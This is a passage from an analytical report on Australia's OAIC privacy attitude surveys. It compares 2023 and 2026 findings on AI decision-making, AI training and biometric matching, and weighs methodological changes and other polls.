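The survey seems less useful in disputes over facial recognition. The OAIC ruled on the collection of biometric information by Clearview AI and the convenience store chain 7-Eleven in 2021, two years before the survey. DP-REG's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a joint letter from four regulators to the Senate committee, reports that the OAIC was investigating the retailers Bunnings and Kmart by 2024. The Privacy Commissioner later found against both retailers, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of the decision against Bunnings.

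Whether a shop has broken the Privacy Act depends on matters such as consent, notice and the exceptions in the Act, not on public opinion. The 2023 survey also found no clear majority for or against shops using one-to-many matching to exclude customers, so either side could have quoted it.

### Costs, and what people actually do

Opponents of stricter rules have mostly objected to their cost. Simon Bush, who runs the Australian Information Industry Association, told the Senate committee that it would be unfair to make companies give everyone their algorithms after investing tens of billions of dollars. His objection is compatible with the survey's findings. Fifty-nine per cent considered a clear explanation of how AI makes decisions essential, but a company can explain a decision without publishing its code. The automated decision-making obligation also excludes commercially confidential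 information.

A similar disagreement arose over the Productivity Commission's work on data and digital technology. The OAIC opposed giving businesses an alternative way to comply with privacy law, saying this would undermine effective regulation. It wanted productivity reforms to centre on community trust. The 2023 answers don't show how much protection is worth higher prices or slower services, because the AI questions mentioned neither.

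A more general objection is that people's stated attitudes to privacy differ from their behaviour, which researchers often call the privacy paradox. People say privacy matters to them, then hand over personal information for a small discount or accept terms they haven't read. On this view, their behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. The 2023 survey offers some support for this, since most respondents didn't regularly read privacy policies and over half thought it fair enough that they had to share some personal information to use a service.

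The usual reply is that behaviour reveals preferences only when people have a real choice, and the survey also supports this. Half of respondents believed they had no choice but to accept what a service did with their data, and only 32% felt in control of their privacy. Three in five cared about their data privacy but didn't know what to do about it. People in that position may well click "accept" even though they want stronger rules.

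The reply is especially strong for automated decisions. A shopper can refuse a loyalty card, but someone applying for a government pension can't apply elsewhere, and people can't avoid an automated decision they haven't been told about. The objection is stronger against using the survey to predict behaviour. The 61% who were uncomfortable with businesses using AI to make decisions about them would not necessarily leave a bank that did so, particularly if its loans were cheaper.

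## What the 2026 survey found and how far it can be compared

The OAIC repeated the survey from 16 to 30 March 2026 and published the results on 28 May. This time the Social Research Centre, an Australian research company, questioned 1,504 adults, 14 of them by telephone and the rest online. In its media release, the OAIC (2026) gave the number as 1,511. The results in *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) look much worse for AI than those of 2023, but some of the difference probably comes from changes in how the OAIC ran the survey.

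### AI questions from both years

| Answer | 2023 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using my personal information is one of the biggest privacy risks | 43% | 69% | +26 |
| Significant AI-informed decisions are not fair and reasonable | 70% | 91% | +21 |
| I should have a right to know about ADM that could affect me | 89% | 91% | +2 |
| At least one condition is essential before AI makes a decision | 96% | 96% | 0 |
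| *Conditions called essential:* | | | |
| Human review | 73% | 81% | +8 |
| Being told that AI is being used | 71% | 79% | +8 |
| Strict privacy rules | 69% | 76% | +7 |
| Being able to challenge the decision | 64% | 72% | +8 |
| A right to request information about AI decisions | 68% | 70% | +2 |
| Validation of the AI's accuracy | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| Testing for bias and discrimination | 57% | 68% | +11 |
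| A clear explanation | 59% | 63% | +4 |

The 96% again counts everyone who wanted at least one condition, so it had almost no room to rise. The eight individual conditions are more informative. People ticked an average of 5.2 of them in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. Support for validation of accuracy rose most, but that comparison is weak because the 2023 option specified validation "by a third party" and the 2026 option didn't. The option on strict privacy rules also changed, with the 2026 version covering outside companies that supply the AI.

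The 91% support for a right to know about ADM appears in the report's chapter on privacy legislation, away from the other AI results. The question used the same social media example as in 2023. The two-point increase isn't good evidence of stronger support, because the share answering "don't know" fell from 6% to 1%. Opposition also rose, from 5% to about 8%, calculated as the remainder.

"Don't know" answers matter more for the fairness question. In 2023, 70% called significant AI-informed decisions unfair, 19% called them fair and 10% didn't know. In 2026, 91% called them unfair, leaving at most 9% for all other answers. The OAIC doesn't explain whether the new questionnaire made "don't know" harder to choose. Excluding the people who didn't know in 2023 raises that year's figure to 79% (70 out of 89) and reduces the increase from 21 points to about 12.

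The same adjustment cuts the increase for selling personal information from 9 points to about 3, and for targeting advertising to children from 7 points to about 3. AI decisions therefore still stand out. However, the 2026 report describes them with two examples, hiring and loan eligibility, which the published 2023 wording does not include. People may have found it easier to object to a refused loan than to an unspecified "significant effect".

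The 2026 report has no new figures for how comfortable people were with businesses or government agencies using AI to make decisions about them.

### New questions about AI

In 2026 the OAIC added questions about training AI models, a topic the 2023 survey had barely covered. Ninety-three per cent said that using personal information to train AI models and products, such as chatbots, was not fair and reasonable. Seventy-one per cent found it unacceptable (45% very unacceptable) for an organisation to use information people had provided for a service to train AI after that service had ended.

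The second figure is probably lower because people could choose a neutral answer to the question about acceptability, while the fairness question had previously offered only yes, no and "don't know". Opposition to training also varied by language, with 75% of people who speak only English at home finding training after the end of a service unacceptable, compared with 59% of those who speak another language.

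Another new question asked how acceptable four uses of AI were when they involved people's personal information:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Neither | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Facial recognition or biometric identification | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Customer service chatbots | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Automated eligibility or risk decisions, such as loans or benefits | 25% | 22% | 53% |

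The last row is hard to reconcile with the 91% who called significant AI-informed decisions unfair. Both questions used loans as an example, yet only 53% found automated eligibility decisions unacceptable. At least 16% must have called AI-informed decisions unfair while accepting automated ones about eligibility, even if all of the other 9% also accepted the automated ones. Quoting the 91% as the share of Australians opposed to AI in lending therefore overstates the evidence.

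The 64% for fraud detection has a different weakness, which is that the question named a purpose most people support and did not mention mistakes, though a false alarm could lock an innocent customer out of their account. People aged 18 to 24 were more sceptical, with 32% finding this use unacceptable compared with 14% of everyone older. Only 126 people were in that age group, but the 18-point gap is much wider than the group's margin of error of about 8 points.

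The list of conditions also gained three items about outside AI companies. Eighty per cent considered it essential that these companies not keep personal information longer than necessary, 76% that it not be used to train external AI systems without consent, and 74% that organisations tell people if they will share it with an outside AI company. The second item suggests that some of the 93% who called training unfair might accept it if they were asked first.

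Only 4% of respondents considered AI companies trustworthy, while 78% considered them untrustworthy. The OAIC's media release shortened this to "Trust in AI (4%)", but the question was about how companies protect and use personal information. A person could trust a chatbot's answers but not trust its maker with their medical history. AI companies were a new category in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 4%, although trust in technology companies in general fell from 39% to 17%.

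Pane (2026) wrote in *2026 Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* that trust in emerging technology had "hit an absolute floor". Pane chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, and wants tight limits on training AI with information that people provided for a particular service. The 93% and 71% figures are better evidence for those limits than the 4% figure because they come from questions about training.

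One new result is hard to interpret even on its own. The Social Research Centre asked people which organisations they "expect more responsible use of AI" from, and 72% chose government agencies while 35% chose online retailers. Some respondents may have meant that they trust agencies to behave better, and others that agencies ought to meet a higher standard.

### Biometric information

The biometric questions changed less than the AI questions, and the answers moved in both directions:

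| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfortable with one-to-one matching** | | |
| Passport control | 67% | 65% |
| Using personal devices | 55% | 61% |
| Verifying age online | 42% | 33% |
| Accessing a service from a business | 36% | 27% |
| **Comfortable with one-to-many matching** | | |
| Police, for public safety | 60% | 57% |
| Gambling venues identifying people who have excluded themselves | 45% | 50% |
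| Shops excluding customers for past behaviour | 40% | 39% |
| Shopping centres targeting advertisements | 17% | 9% |
| **Comfortable with biometric analysis** | | |
| Estimating age, sex, gender or ethnicity | 36% | 25% |
| Identifying feelings or emotional state | 27% | 18% |
| **Trust to collect and use biometric information** | | |
| Government agencies | 57% | 60% |
| Businesses | 24% | 13% |

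Biometric analysis lost the most support, with average comfort across its four uses falling by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for one-to-one matching and 2 for one-to-many matching. Comfort with shops excluding customers hardly changed, so there was still no majority on either side of that dispute. However, 45% called facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks, up from 27%.

The fall in trust in businesses is one of the more convincing changes. The wording was the same in both years, and 11 points is about four times what sampling error could explain. Trust in government agencies, police and border security held steady, though it should have fallen too if the new sample had simply been more suspicious of everyone. The 2020 figure for businesses was 23%, so the 2023 result doesn't look like an outlier either. But members of commercial survey panels may be unusually trusting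 of companies in particular.

### What changed besides opinion

The most important change was the switch from an online research panel to a probability-based panel, Life in Australia. The 2026 figures are probably better estimates of what Australians think, but they are harder to compare with the earlier ones. If the 2023 panel was more at ease with technology than the public, part of the measured increase in concern since then comes from the change of panel.

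The OAIC (2026) records the switch in its description of the survey's methods but doesn't estimate its effect, which it could have done by asking both kinds of panel the same questions at the same time. The 2026 weights also corrected for education and for speaking a language other than English at home. It isn't clear whether the 2023 weights did the same, which matters because opinions on AI training differed by language.

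Respondents in 2026 also read a different explanation of AI. The new text, reproduced in the OAIC's *Glossary*, adds that organisations may use systems from commercial providers, "e.g. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini", and that this "may involve sharing your personal information with those companies". The 2023 explanation could have made people think of a bank calculating a credit score with its own software, while the new one suggests a bank sending the application to a chatbot company. Some organisations may now do this, but people who object to it more haven't necessarily changed their minds about a bank using its own software.

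### Two changes worked through

The margin of error for a change between two surveys combines the uncertainty in both:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave an answer in each year, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who faced the question.

The share who saw AI as a privacy risk rose from 43% of 1,626 people in 2023 to 69% of 1,504 in 2026. That 26-point rise is almost eight times the margin of error for the difference, which is about 3.4 points. The share comfortable with police using one-to-many matching fell from 60% of 1,653 to 57% of 1,504. The margin is again about 3.4 points, so this 3-point change could easily be chance.

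The formula treats both samples as random and the questions as identical, so it can't rule out that the change in method contributed to the 26-point rise. One reason to suspect it did is that the share of respondents ticking each of the 16 risks rose, even for risks with little connection to AI, such as organisations storing information insecurely (60% to 77%). The average respondent ticked about 9.5 risks in 2026, up from 7.1. Australians may have become more worried about all of them, and 87% said they were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier. But the new panel's members may also have worked through the list more patiently, since people who rush tend to leave boxes blank.

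Comparing AI with similar items on the list removes some of this effect. Foreign surveillance, profiling, and devices listening to people started at between 41% and 48% in 2023 and rose by 15 to 19 points, which was 7 to 11 points less than AI. AI also moved from tenth place to fifth. Only credit reporting rose more than AI, by 29 points, and the OAIC warned that it had added an explanation to that option.

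Even the extra 7 to 11 points might be partly due to the mention of ChatGPT and data sharing, if respondents read the explanation before they saw the list, but the OAIC has not published the order of the questions. So concern about AI probably grew faster than concern about comparable risks, but by much less than 26 points.

The small change in the police result between the surveys doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same, because the switch of panels could have hidden a real shift.

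### Other Australian surveys

Other organisations' surveys help to check whether opinion really moved. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, asked Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits to society against its potential risks. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. According to Property Update (2026), a property news website, the 2026 poll covered 2,013 people from 2 to 15 March. It finished the day before the OAIC's survey began.

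The polling company Roy Morgan asked by text message whether AI "creates more problems than it solves". In August 2023, 57% of 1,481 people aged 16 and over said it did, according to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023). Roy Morgan ran that poll with the advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety. By October 2025 the figure was 65% of 3,543 adults, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

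Roy Morgan used text messages both times, so a change of survey method like the OAIC's can't explain its 8-point rise, though the minimum age changed from 16 to 18. Together the two polls make it likely that Australians really became more negative about AI. They are less useful for judging how much of the OAIC's 26-point rise was real, because they asked about AI's overall effects rather than personal information. Their increases of 8 and 12 points are close to what remains of the OAIC's after the adjustments above, but the questions differ so much that this could be a coincidence. Neither question was about biometric information, so these polls can't confirm the fall in trust in businesses that collect it.
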